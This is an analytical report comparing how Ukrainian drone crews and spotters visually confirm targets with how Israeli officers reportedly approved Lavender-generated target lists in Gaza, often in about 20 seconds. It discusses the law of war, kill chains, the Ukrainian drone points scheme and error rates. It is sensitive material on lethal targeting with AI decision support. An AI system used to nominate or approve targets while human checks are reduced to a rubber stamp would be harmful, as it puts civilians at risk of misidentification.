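# Visual confirmation by drone crews and spotters compared with approval of machine-generated target lists

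## What it means to confirm a target before a strike

Target confirmation is the check an armed force makes, before it fires, that a person, vehicle or building is what the force takes it to be. In Ukraine, confirmation is usually visual. A drone pilot or a spotter (an observer who locates a target and corrects fire onto it) looks at the target, directly or through live video, shortly before or during the strike. Reports from Gaza, and in part from the 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran, instead describe software that produces or processes long lists of targets and officers who approve the entries quickly, sometimes in seconds. Ukraine also uses software to find targets, however, and makes some strikes that nobody watches live.

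James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission that supports Ukraine's forces, describes the Ukrainian practice in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator has thirty live drone feeds on one screen. Software detects a probable vehicle in another crew's video, and an alert flashes beside that feed. A person looks at the picture, decides what the vehicle is and posts it to a shared map with the coordinates, the time, the image and the reporting user's handle. The vehicle is inside the unit's area, and the local commander already has authority to act. While a strike crew works out whether it has the range and the time, the reconnaissance crew can keep its camera on the vehicle. If the strike crew is unsure, it can ask the people who found the vehicle whether the vehicle is still moving.

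The Gaza scene comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and The Guardian. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott set their accounts beside the Israeli army's denials in April 2024. By the officers' account, an analyst works through a list of names from Lavender, software that reportedly rates how likely people in Gaza are to belong to an armed group. The analyst opens an entry, spends about 20 seconds on it and approves it. The officers described their own role as a "rubber stamp". The analyst sees only a record about a man, who may be anywhere. The army replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that nobody may treat its contents as a list of confirmed operatives.

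### The steps of a kill chain

Soldiers call the process of finding a target, striking it and checking the result a kill chain. Armies divide it differently, but five steps cover both cases: find, identify, approve, strike and assess.

Finding means detecting something worth examining, through a sensor or a database. It becomes a nominated target when a person or program proposes it for attack, but at that stage nobody has approved it. Software now does much of this work, mainly because there is too much material for people to review. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI goes through more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026).

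Identifying a target means deciding what it is. In the Ukrainian workflow, Andreasen writes, a person classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, as a "howitzer" if the picture is clear and as a "car" or "unknown" if it is not.

Approval is the decision to attack, made by someone with the authority to do so. In Ukraine, that is often the commander responsible for the area. In the standard American process, the report goes from the sensor to an intelligence section and then to a headquarters that ranks it. Another cell picks the weapon, and the order comes back down. Elliott cites the academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe an Israeli "target room" where lawyers and senior intelligence officers review the software's recommendations. Mimran adds that the lawyers and the commander sometimes send a recommendation back.

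A target can still be checked during the strike if someone can see it and call the weapon off. For *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) watched a drone operation run from an underground command post against a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's position, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first one missed, and the officer sent the location and video of the failed attack to drone teams from two other units so they could try.

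That video was already part of the last step, assessment, in which someone checks what the weapon hit. The result informs the next attack. Another officer showed the reporters a Russian howitzer's entry on Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map. The entry recorded when crews first saw the gun, how often they had attacked it and which units had done so. A crew that reads the entry is less likely to waste a drone on a wreck.

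A human check can sit at any of these steps, but it catches different mistakes at each. Someone who reviews the identification can catch a misread image. The approving officer can catch thin intelligence or too many people living next door, but only if the file shows them. Only a person watching during the strike can catch a late change, such as the truck driving off or a family walking into the frame. A check after the strike is too late to protect the people who were there, but without it a force doesn't know how often it is wrong. Software is now used along the whole chain. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence institute, lists AI tools that merge intelligence, spot and track objects, match weapons to targets, estimate harm to bystanders and assess the damage afterwards. An outsider therefore learns very little from an assurance that there is "a human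 in the loop" without knowing which step the human is at and what the human can see there.

Elliott and Cox disagree about whether the staff who decide what counts as a target should be separate from the staff who choose the weapon. Elliott argues that they should, so that the people doing the killing do not also choose whom to kill. He is alarmed by an Israeli planning tool that, as Mimran and Dahan describe it, merges the two stages. Cox, a former military lawyer who replied beneath the article, called such a separation misguided. He said that in his experience the two staffs work side by side for good reason, and that separating them would raise the risk to civilians. His argument is persuasive for human staffs, because two officers who work together can still disagree, but it is weaker for a program that merges the stages, because there may be no second officer to object.

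The times quoted for Gaza and Ukraine also should not be compared directly. The 20 seconds in the Gaza scene are review time, which a person spends judging whether one nominated target is valid. Ukrainian units usually quote kill-chain time, which runs from the first report to the strike and includes typing, flying and loading. A short kill chain may include a careful look at the target or none at all.

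### Three questions a check may answer

"Confirming" a target can mean answering any of three questions. Is the object there now? What is it? May the force lawfully attack it?

For a howitzer in a field, one look at live video comes close to settling whether it is there, what it is, and whether it is a military objective, because the law treats a howitzer as one by its nature. Video of a car also shows that it is there and that it is a car, but whether anyone may attack it depends on who is using it and for what, which the video may not show.

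People are even harder to confirm. A soldier in uniform near the front line is a lawful target, but a man in ordinary clothes in a city is one only if he belongs to an armed force or is taking a direct part in the fighting at the time. A database may hold information about him that no camera can show, such as his calls and contacts, but it may also hold very little. Lavender's real settings are not public, but Elliott gives an invented example of a model that looks for men of fighting age with a connection to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. An analyst would learn almost nothing from a match about whether the man is a lawful target, and killing him on that output alone would be, in Elliott's words, "reckless and undeniably criminal".

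Approving a name, then, answers at most part of the second question. It leaves open whether the man is at the address when the bomb arrives and who is there with him. Live video can show what is there now, but it tends to be poor evidence of the status of anything that does not look military. A file can establish identity well but goes out of date. An outdated file seems to have led to the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, which RUSI's commentators attribute to faulty historical data. Checking that there was a building at those coordinates would not have caught the error, because there was one, the school.

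A strike can kill civilians even when the target was correctly confirmed. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, the law of war) distinguishes civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and judged not excessive from those that result from misidentifying the target. Confirmation mainly guards against misidentification.

### The duty to verify

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no rule protects it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected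 harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if it is unclear whether that person is one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for places such as houses, schools and places of worship.

The verification clause applies to those who plan or decide on an attack. The cancellation clause doesn't specify who must act, which suggests that it also applies to the pilot. A speaker at the 2021 Sanremo round table took much the same view, in remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021). The speaker held that the duty of precaution lasts until the attack, and sometimes through it, and applies to anyone with the authority and practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level, but the speaker saw no basis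 for that in the text.

The duty to confirm a target depends heavily on the meaning of "feasible". *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, collects the declarations states made when they joined. Canada takes the word to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones. Austria considers the information a commander actually had at the time. Belgium goes further and also considers information the commander could feasibly have obtained. On Belgium's reading, an army with a drone already overhead has less excuse for not looking again.

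Article 57 prescribes no method and no minimum time. A twenty-second review is therefore not unlawful in itself, and an attacker watching a live feed can still breach the duty. There is also no agreed degree of certainty that an attacker must reach. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject the common idea of a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough", partly because armed forces do not work that way. If they are right, the circumstances matter a great deal. For example, an attacker has more time to check a house that will still be there tomorrow than a rocket launcher that is about to fire.

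Treaties bind only the states that join them. The United Nations (2024) lists Russia as a party to Protocol I since 1989 and Ukraine since 1990, so the protocol governs their war directly. The UN lists Israel and the United States only under Protocol III, which created an additional protective emblem, and does not list Iran. The United States and Iran signed Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it.

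Customary law binds those three. It consists of rules that states follow because they accept them as law. According to the ICRC's casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities, including feasible precautions, are part of customary law as well as the Protocol, and they apply to conflicts within states as well as between them. The duty to verify therefore does not depend on how lawyers classify the war in Gaza.

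The rule on doubt is less secure. The first edition of the US military's law of war manual, in 2015, denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point. The Pentagon reversed itself in July 2023. Another Lieber Institute post, *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, quotes the new wording: decision-makers must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to the institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). The manual guides American personnel and does not bind Israel or Iran. It also leaves a question open for machine-generated lists, because a program's score is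 information, but the quoted wording does not specify how good a score must be before it "indicates" that a target is a military objective.

### How good the evidence is

The Ukrainian side is the better documented of the two, but mostly by people with a reason to view it favourably. Méheut and Konovalova reported for The New York Times from inside command posts, but their hosts decided what they could watch. Several of the people who explain Delta in their article helped to build it or now run its development. CEPA's *The Heart of War* also quotes a member of Aerorozvidka, the volunteer group that created the system. Andreasen saw the elements of the process himself, but he argues that the US Army should license Delta, and he repeats the Ukrainian defence ministry's figures for the performance of its detection software. Both eyewitness accounts explain well how the process runs and how fast,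 but neither counts the times a crew misidentified a target.

The evidence from Gaza is conflicting testimony. The officers are anonymous, and Cox is right that readers cannot tell how much each of them saw or what grudges they hold. But when they describe their own unit's conduct as a rubber stamp, they also make themselves look bad. The army rejects the overall picture and stresses that its analysts draw on several sources of intelligence, but Elliott notes that it does not explicitly deny the 20-second review. He suggests that the army is describing how the process should work, while the officers are describing what happened in the first weeks of the war. This explanation fits both accounts, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody has published the approval logs that would test it.

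Public information about how the United States confirms targets comes mostly from official descriptions and leaks. A 2024 government release described how Maven, the American targeting software, helps soldiers identify targets and commanders approve strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the war in Iran, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Only a leak to The Washington Post revealed that the Minab school was on an American target list. In March 2026, Chatham House found it unclear how far the US was using Maven in Iran, and RUSI could not establish how much human oversight there was.

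No public dataset compares how often visual confirmation and approval of machine-generated lists lead to strikes on the wrong target. Building one would require each force's counts of targets nominated, targets rejected at review, strikes made and strikes later found to be mistaken. Armed forces keep such records secret, if they keep them at all. The figure that most resembles an accuracy rate comes from the Ukrainian ministry, which says its software identifies 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. This measures how much the software detects, but not how often it flags a tractor as a tank or how often the person reviewing the alert agrees.

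## How a target is confirmed in Ukraine, from drone feed to strike

In a typical Ukrainian drone strike, two crews see the target. A reconnaissance crew films it first. Someone then identifies the target and posts it to Delta, and a commander decides whether to attack. Finally, a strike crew finds the target again through its own drone's camera. Any of these people can stop the strike, but they work with different information and under different pressures.

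### Finding the target on video

Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* describes a night in 2025 at a command post of the 412th Nemesis Regiment, a drone unit on the Zaporizhzhia front. A scout insisted that a white rectangle moving across the black-and-white night-vision feed was a tank. When the picture sharpened, the others could see the gun, which glowed white because it was still hot from firing. The identification depended on shape and heat, and on several people looking at the same screen.

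A front-line headquarters receives far more video than its staff can watch. A territorial defence battalion first developed Vezha, the part of Delta that shows many drone feeds on one screen. The defence ministry integrated it into Delta in 2024, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The operator Andreasen describes picks his thirty feeds from a larger pool by unit and area. They come from crews supporting the current operation and from neighbouring crews whose cameras cover some of the same area. If a vehicle appears only on a feed he has not picked, either that feed's crew or software has to notice it.

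That software is Avengers, which searches drone video in the background, mainly for vehicles and military equipment. Its performance figures all come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In 2024 the ministry said that Avengers detected 12,000 vehicles and pieces of equipment a week and reduced errors from fatigue (*12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*). At a London conference in 2025, it said that the software detected 70 percent of visible vehicles and equipment and took 2.2 seconds to detect a single item (*Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*). By August 2026 the ministry was reporting more than 100,000 streams a month and real-time detection of 70 percent of all targets, according to Janes, the defence publisher.

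"All targets" is a wider claim than "vehicles and equipment", and the difference matters because Russian troops now often advance on foot in small groups, and a soldier under trees is harder to detect than a tank. If the rate stayed at 70 percent once the count included infantry, the software has improved a good deal. But the ministry may have described the old measurement more loosely, and its 2025 release doesn't explain how anyone tested the software. The ministry also has an interest in reporting impressive numbers. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Britain and Denmark signed agreements in 2026 for access to Avengers Labs, the platform on which developers train such models.

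The 2.2 seconds covers only the time the software takes to produce an alert. Nobody has published how long the person who receives an alert usually looks at it.

It is also unclear how much of the video Avengers covers. Delta carried more than 75,000 streams a day in mid-2026, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. That is more than two million a month, and if the ministry counts streams the same way for both systems, Avengers searches less than 5 percent of them. But the Avengers figure may cover only some kinds of drone. When a deputy minister gave the earlier figure of 50,000 streams a month in 2025, he was talking about fixed-wing drones (*Over 50,000 video streams monthly*). Either way, crews still have to find many targets without Avengers. Some have help from the drone's own software, which Andreasen saw drawing boxes and probable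 labels on the pilot's display in footage.

Méheut and Konovalova, reporting for The New York Times in August 2026, describe coloured frames flickering over the live video in the command post they visited. Green marked Russian equipment, blue marked Ukrainian forces, and orange meant that friend and foe were hard to tell apart. The soldier running along the tree line appeared in a red frame.

An orange frame means the picture alone isn't enough, but the duty officer can also check Delta, which shows Ukrainian and Russian positions on the same map. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, told CEPA that tools like Delta have greatly reduced friendly fire. She gave no figures, but this is plausible because a shared map makes it easier to know who is in a given tree line. The map is much better for ruling out Ukrainian soldiers than civilians, who do not report their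 positions to it.

### From a picture to an entry on Delta

The person who reviews an Avengers alert is the first who can stop a strike, by dismissing the alert. The reviewer can also post the object under a cautious label, so that the next person to read the entry knows about the doubt. Delta never deletes data, according to CSIS, so an investigator could in principle find out who labeled a vehicle as military and which picture they were looking at.

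Intelligence staff may correct the entry, combine it with other reports, refine the classification and distribute the result across the force. In Andreasen's account, they do this while the strike crew is already preparing. Their review can stop a strike if they find a mistake in time, but the strike can go ahead without it. When a target is about to disappear, one person's classification may be the only formal identification before the local commander decides.

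Most entries in Delta never lead to an attack. Troops add more than eight million objects each month, roughly forty for every drone hit that the ministry recorded in June 2026. Many entries must be repeat sightings, or trenches and obstacles that commanders need to know about when planning a move. Adding an object to Delta therefore doesn't approve it for attack, and often doesn't even nominate it as a target.

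The main danger is that target information goes out of date. Andreasen warns that a stale coordinate or a weak identification can send a working drone to the wrong place, and he wants American units to practise handling duplicate reports, conflicting classifications, decoys and compromised accounts. Delta's dependence on the internet adds to the danger, because its data sits on servers abroad and front-line units mostly reach it through Starlink satellite terminals. A crew that loses its connection still has the last version of the map it received, but cannot tell from it what has moved since.

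### Who can order or refuse the strike

Senior commanders set the priorities, boundaries and restrictions in advance, and the local commander decides within those limits. Higher headquarters see the same map and can redirect the effort. They can also stop a strike, but only if they notice the target and step in.

The chief of staff, whose call sign is Vito, gave the orders at the Nemesis command post. He had no military training before his call-up in 2024 and was not yet an officer. When the tank appeared, he told his staff to claim it. A planning soldier on a channel shared with other units replied that a National Guard drone group wanted it too, and Vito told him to say that Nemesis had claimed it first. The staff had to settle which unit would get the tank. Ukrainska Pravda's reporters describe no discussion of whether it was a lawful target, and there was hardly anything to discuss, since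 it was a Russian tank whose gun was still hot.

None of the drones was ready, so a ground crew had to remove the payload from one and fit anti-armour munitions in the dark. While the drone was in the air, someone else's FPV hit the tank. The tank reversed away at full speed, and the crew chased it until the drone's battery fell below 20 percent, then turned back. A bomber crew can call off an attack at almost any time during the flight. This crew did so because the drone might not have made it home, although the tank was still as valid a target as before.

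### The strike crew looks again

For *The Kyiv Independent's 'He's mine'*, a reporter spent a day in December 2024 with a four-person FPV team near Kupiansk, in north-eastern Ukraine. Skhid commanded the team and navigated, Skuba flew the drones through video goggles, and Strilok attached and armed the munitions in the next dugout (all three names are call signs). Reconnaissance colleagues had found about six Russian infantrymen creeping through a snowy tree line. Skhid told his commander that the team would get to work, then used the soldiers' heat signatures to pinpoint their position while the first drone was being prepared.

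The flight took about four minutes. Skhid, who was watching the pilot's feed, saw the first soldier before Skuba did and called out the soldier's position. So two people looked at the target during the approach, and either could have objected. The reconnaissance drone was also filming, but its stream lagged by a few seconds. For the last few seconds of an FPV attack, the attacking drone's camera gives the only current view, and only the pilot can turn the drone away.

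The pilot has good reasons to be quick. A stray branch can bring the drone down, and if he hovers while he looks for a gap, the soldier below may shoot it. One man shot down two drones that day. Cost matters much less, because each drone costs $300 to $500 and the battalion could use two or more on a single infantryman. A pilot who flies by hand can at least react to what he sees. According to Andreasen, many experienced pilots prefer this to target lock, partly because they can recognise when the automatic tracking has locked onto the wrong thing.

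A heavy bomber drone gives its crew more time to look. On the same night as the tank chase, the Nemesis crew targeted a mansion that Russian troops had seized for a command post. The regiment had watched it for a long time, and by day the observers had seen many soldiers, vehicles being loaded and checkpoints at the entrance. On the first flight, the planning soldier could not match anything on the night camera to the house in the daytime footage, so the drone circled, dropped nothing and returned for new batteries. The crew found the building on a later flight.

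That second look kept the crew from bombing a house it couldn't recognise, but it checked only the location. The night camera could confirm that this was the same roof, but not who was under it at the time. For that, the crew had to rely on the earlier days of watching, which had provided the evidence that soldiers were using the house. Without that evidence, the crew would have had to presume that the house was civilian.

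### Spotters and artillery

Strilok served as an assault soldier early in the full-scale invasion and remembered mostly artillery, mortars and grenade launchers. The person firing these weapons usually cannot see the target. A spotter reports what the target is and where. The gun crew, several kilometres away, works out the direction and elevation and fires a round. The spotter sees where the shell lands and sends a correction, such as a hundred metres to the left. They repeat this until the shells fall on the target.

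The gunners therefore rely entirely on the spotter for visual confirmation. Between rounds, the spotter can report that the vehicle has left or that someone has walked up to it, and the battery can stop firing. But nobody can call back a shell in flight, and the first rounds may land well away from the target. An FPV pilot can call off an attack much later, though the spotter has the advantage of not having to fly the weapon while he watches.

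Communications were the weak point. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the volunteer group that built Delta, told Méheut and Konovalova that drone sightings once reached the guns through a chain of radio calls, and that the target had often left before a battery could fire. Each relay delayed the confirmation and made it less reliable, because the sighting was older and the description could be garbled along the way.

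Kropyva, software that Ukrainian volunteers began developing in the mid-2010s, lets gunners use a tablet instead of paper maps and hand calculations. It calculates firing solutions, shows where units are and receives reports from observers, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the French institute Ifri. Updates can include corrections for different countries' propellant charges, which matters because Ukraine's army fires donated shells. Kropyva also runs offline, so gunners can keep using it if they lose their connection.

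Kostiuk and colleagues treat Kropyva and GIS Arta as a single development, but they are usually considered separate programs. GIS Arta is best known for assigning a reported target to the gun best placed to fire on it. The programs speed up target reports and firing calculations, but they don't verify that the spotter has correctly identified the target, so a misidentified target also reaches the guns faster.

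Drones have since combined artillery spotting with live video. Delta's mission planner lists artillery correction as a type of drone flight, alongside reconnaissance and strike, and Vezha connects drone crews, artillery and command posts by video and voice. A commander can watch the same video as the spotter and stop the fire himself, whereas under the radio system he had only the spotter's description. Delta and Kropyva share data, but CSIS found in late 2024 that the two were not fully integrated, so an update in one did not necessarily reach everyone using the other.

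### Video proof of a hit

After an attack, the reconnaissance drone's video shows the result. Near Kupiansk, Skhid waited for the delayed stream after the first attack and saw no explosion. The munition was a dud, so he called for another drone. After the next attack, the stream showed a puff of smoke and the soldier lying still. Even with video, a crew can't always be sure a target is dead. Skhid said some tree lines were full of corpses, and he often could not tell a dead man from one pretending to be dead.

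Units can now use the same video to earn equipment through a government scheme, the Army of Drones Bonus. A unit uploads video and photographs of a strike to Delta. Reviewers check the claim and credit points, which the unit spends on drones and other equipment in an online catalogue. The catalogue belongs to Brave1, a government programme that connects troops with weapons makers, and its specialists also verify the strikes. Orders take about ten days on average to arrive, according to the defence ministry's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*.

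Each claimed strike needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). One usually comes from the attacking drone and ends at impact. The other must come from another source, often a reconnaissance drone. The rule therefore gives units a reason to keep a second camera on the target, but only for strikes they hope to claim. The second camera helps with confirmation before the strike as well as after it.

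The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes the reviewers working in an anonymous office block in Kyiv in 2025. They sorted thousands of strikes a day into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. Concealed artillery gave them the most trouble because Russian crews dig their guns in well. The ministry's published totals make the same distinction and include shelters and drones shot down as well as people and vehicles. Averre notes that a hit means only that the drone struck its designated target, which may have survived.

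Reviewers have let false claims through. In *Destruction rating* (2025), the journalist Yurii Butusov investigated a brigade that reported destroying more targets in December 2024 than any other unit in its area, including several famous drone units. Neighbouring units, who knew what had been happening there, did not believe it. Butusov found that the database had counted some single deaths several times. It also listed two four-man assault groups as killed, although the video did not show this, and an armoured vehicle as destroyed, although nothing had hit it. The brigade had checked its own claims less strictly than its neighbours had, and supervision in Kyiv had slackened during a dispute over who controlled the distribution of drones. The brigade lost 300 points, and adjacent units gained the right to check each other's claims.

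The case supports the scheme in one respect, because the videos let someone go back and find the errors. It also shows that a "confirmed" strike was at the time only as reliable as the people checking it. Neighbouring units are probably a better safeguard than the office in Kyiv, since they know the ground and compete for the same drones. But Butusov also saw a drawback, since units start to compete for targets once they can see each other's results.

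### What the proof leaves open

A good pair of videos proves that a drone hit something and usually shows what it was, but it doesn't establish whether the attack was lawful. *Ready Soldier One* (2025), by US Army lawyers Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski for the Lieber Institute, makes the best case that filming attacks is connected to their lawfulness. A crew that must film its attacks leaves a record of what it could see when it decided to strike, which investigators can use later. Knowing this may deter crimes. The video may also show which precautions the crew took, and it can protect soldiers against false accusations.

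Bird and Lukomski also see the gaps. They could not establish whether units must submit all their footage, and a unit that can choose has no reason to submit a doubtful strike. They presume that only lawful strikes earn points, but add that the scheme does not seem designed to question a crew's decisions. The reviewers' known task is to decide whether a strike hit and how much damage it did. Since early 2026 Delta has also recorded drone missions in a module that replaced paper reports, so the army could compare flights with claims and ask about any flights missing from the claims. However, these records are not video, and the ministry presents the module as a way to measure performance.

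A verified hit can leave unclear whether the soldier was trying to surrender. In one clip that a unit of Ukraine's National Guard submitted for points in 2026, a Russian soldier sees the drone closing in, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The picture cuts out, and a second video shows him motionless in the field. The Washington Post, which could not verify the footage, interpreted the gesture as panic. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and does not try to escape. The raised hands could have signalled surrender, but the soldier was also running, and the pilot had perhaps a second or two to decide. The points required only that the soldier was Russian and that the drone hit him.

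The same article protects a person whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself, provided he does not fight on or try to escape. Late in the day near Kupiansk, Skuba flew another drone at a soldier he had wounded earlier, who was lying on his back and still moving. The Kyiv Independent reports that the crew acted because the man might be evacuated and return to the war. But the rule depends on his condition at the time, regardless of whether he might later recover. After the first explosion he had got up with his rifle and limped on, which counts against protection at that point. By the last flight he was no longer walking. The published account doesn't establish whether he could still defend himself, and a reviewer can confirm a hit without determining this.

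### What the points reward

The government sets the point values to steer the fighting. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," said Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as minister of digital transformation. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points, a damaged one 20 and a multiple rocket launcher up to 50. The reward for killing a soldier had risen from 2 points to 6. In September 2025 the reward for killing or injuring personnel doubled (Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*), which fits the 12 points that Fedorov cited for an infantryman that year. A tank was worth as much as twenty soldiers at 2 points each and would be worth slightly more than three at 12 points if its own value has not changed, but the current list is secret.

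The change was a response to the Russian army pulling back its vehicles and sending small groups on foot. But it also shifted the incentive from the targets that are easiest to identify on video to harder ones. A Russian drone pilot is now worth twice as many points as an infantryman. Units can also earn points for finding drone crews at any distance from the front line, because the programme dropped its distance limit for that kind of reconnaissance (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*).

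Bird and Lukomski worry that a unit chasing points might strike on incomplete intelligence. They expect the shortage of munitions to discourage this, since a crew with few drones will not want to waste one. This argument was somewhat persuasive in June 2025, but the points scheme weakens it. Units receive more drones for verified hits, so those that strike most have the least reason to save them. The monthly number of recorded hits more than doubled between January and October 2026. The scheme would be more reassuring if units lost points for doubtful strikes, but the 300-point penalty in Butusov's case was for claiming strikes that had not happened or claiming the same strike more than once.

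Soldiers complain of other distortions. One, Dymytro, told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Attacking disabled vehicles is not always wasteful, since FPV teams routinely burn out abandoned ones before the Russians can recover and repair them. Near Kupiansk, teams from several brigades were doing this at once, each hoping to get the video. But rewarding the last hit on a wreck gives crews a reason to read Delta's target history less carefully than they should.

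The points system encourages restraint in at least one way. Capturing a Russian soldier earns ten times as many points as killing him, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. A crew that sees a man raise his hands therefore has a reason to wait and find out whether he is surrendering, if it has a way to bring him in.

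## How machine-made target lists were approved in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers said that in Gaza in the autumn of 2023, the main human check came before anyone had located the target, whereas a Ukrainian crew usually makes its last check with a camera on the target. The officers, who had all served in the war and worked with software that nominates people as targets, spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Guardian published a similar account, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared the testimony with it, so both reports rely on the same witnesses.

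### From surveillance data to a list of names

Before the war, the Israeli army reserved the term "human target" for a senior militant whom it was prepared to bomb at home, even with his family there. An officer who proposed such a target had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior, find his address and phone details, and find out when he was at home. Staff could do this for a few dozen names. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. The category then covered tens of thousands of men, and Israeli intelligence did not know who most of them were because it had not routinely tracked junior members.

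The army used Lavender to get the names. According to the officers, the software uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost all of them from 1 to 100. Its developers gave it data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software identified characteristics those men shared and then searched for them in everyone else.

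Nobody has published the characteristics Lavender looks for. A 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, which +972 attributes to the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. Its examples of characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Civilians displaced by war also move and change phones.

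Turning ratings into a list requires a threshold above which a person becomes a target. The head of Unit 8200's data science centre, whom +972 calls "Colonel Yoav", said in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The officers said that during the war the threshold depended partly on how many targets their superiors wanted. A senior officer, B., said that on days when they ran out of targets they attacked at a lower threshold, while superiors shouted at them for more. At its longest, the list held 37,000 people. B. also said that when the definition of a Hamas operative was broad, the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers too.

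A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the software is trained to treat a civil defence worker's pattern of calls as a militant's, it will also give high ratings to other civilians who use their phones in the same way.

### The sample that led to blanket approval

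For about two weeks, intelligence staff used Lavender only as an aid. Then they manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it was right about 90 percent of the time. After that result, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat Lavender's selection of a man almost as an order.

With a sample of 300 names, the margin of sampling error around 90 percent is only three or four percentage points, but the result applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so a longer list is normally less accurate. The officers say the army lowered the threshold on some days, but they do not mention a new sample.

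The checkers' standard for a correct identification is also unclear. +972 describes the 90 percent in one place as accuracy about a person's "affiliation with Hamas" and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. These categories differ greatly because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, the share of lawful targets was lower than 90 percent. The officers also do not explain what evidence the checkers used to decide whether Lavender's identifications were correct.

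Even on the most favourable reading, an error rate of 10 percent on a list of 37,000 means 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of deaths, since nobody has published how many people on the list the air force attacked. One source said the army treated mistakes "statistically". The duty to verify applies to each attack, but the 90 percent figure describes the list as a whole, and an officer cannot use it to tell whether a particular man was marked correctly.

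Two of the officers defended the method. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His worry about grieving soldiers is reasonable, and nobody has measured how often grieving analysts would have been wrong without the software. But the army could have attacked fewer people. Another officer argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, and that only senior commanders were worth an officer's time. He assumed that the army had to attack junior militants in their homes.

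### What the officer checked in 20 seconds

The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he handled dozens of targets a day. In those 20 seconds he checked that the target was male, which he could do by listening to the person's voice. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake. The officer did not have to open the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen the man, and B. felt he had "zero added value as a human". He said staff had checked more at first, but stopped these extra checks once the software seemed to be right most of the time.

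This check could catch only a narrow class of mistakes. An officer who heard a woman would reject the target, which caught cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife but not those where he had given it to his brother or son. B. said that in most of Lavender's mistakes, the phone was in the hands of a relative or "just a random man". The officer would also approve a man who shared a militant's name and nickname, or a policeman whose calls resembled a militant's. The check did not reliably exclude boys either. One source said that operatives were normally over 17, but that this "was not a condition".

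### From a name to a bombed house

Once an officer had approved a man as a target, the army had to find him. Its systems linked people in Gaza to their family houses, and programs such as Where's Daddy? tracked thousands of people at once. When a targeted man came home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. The officers said the army preferred to attack junior men at home because they were easier to find there than during military activity.

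Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Tracking was also a weak form of confirmation, because a phone's location does not prove who is carrying it, and Human Rights Watch (2024) considers the location data too imprecise to establish where a person is.

An officer still had to compare the expected civilian deaths with a limit. Two sources said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. B. recalled that his unit hardly considered civilian deaths in the first week. The limit then fell to five, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and later rose again.

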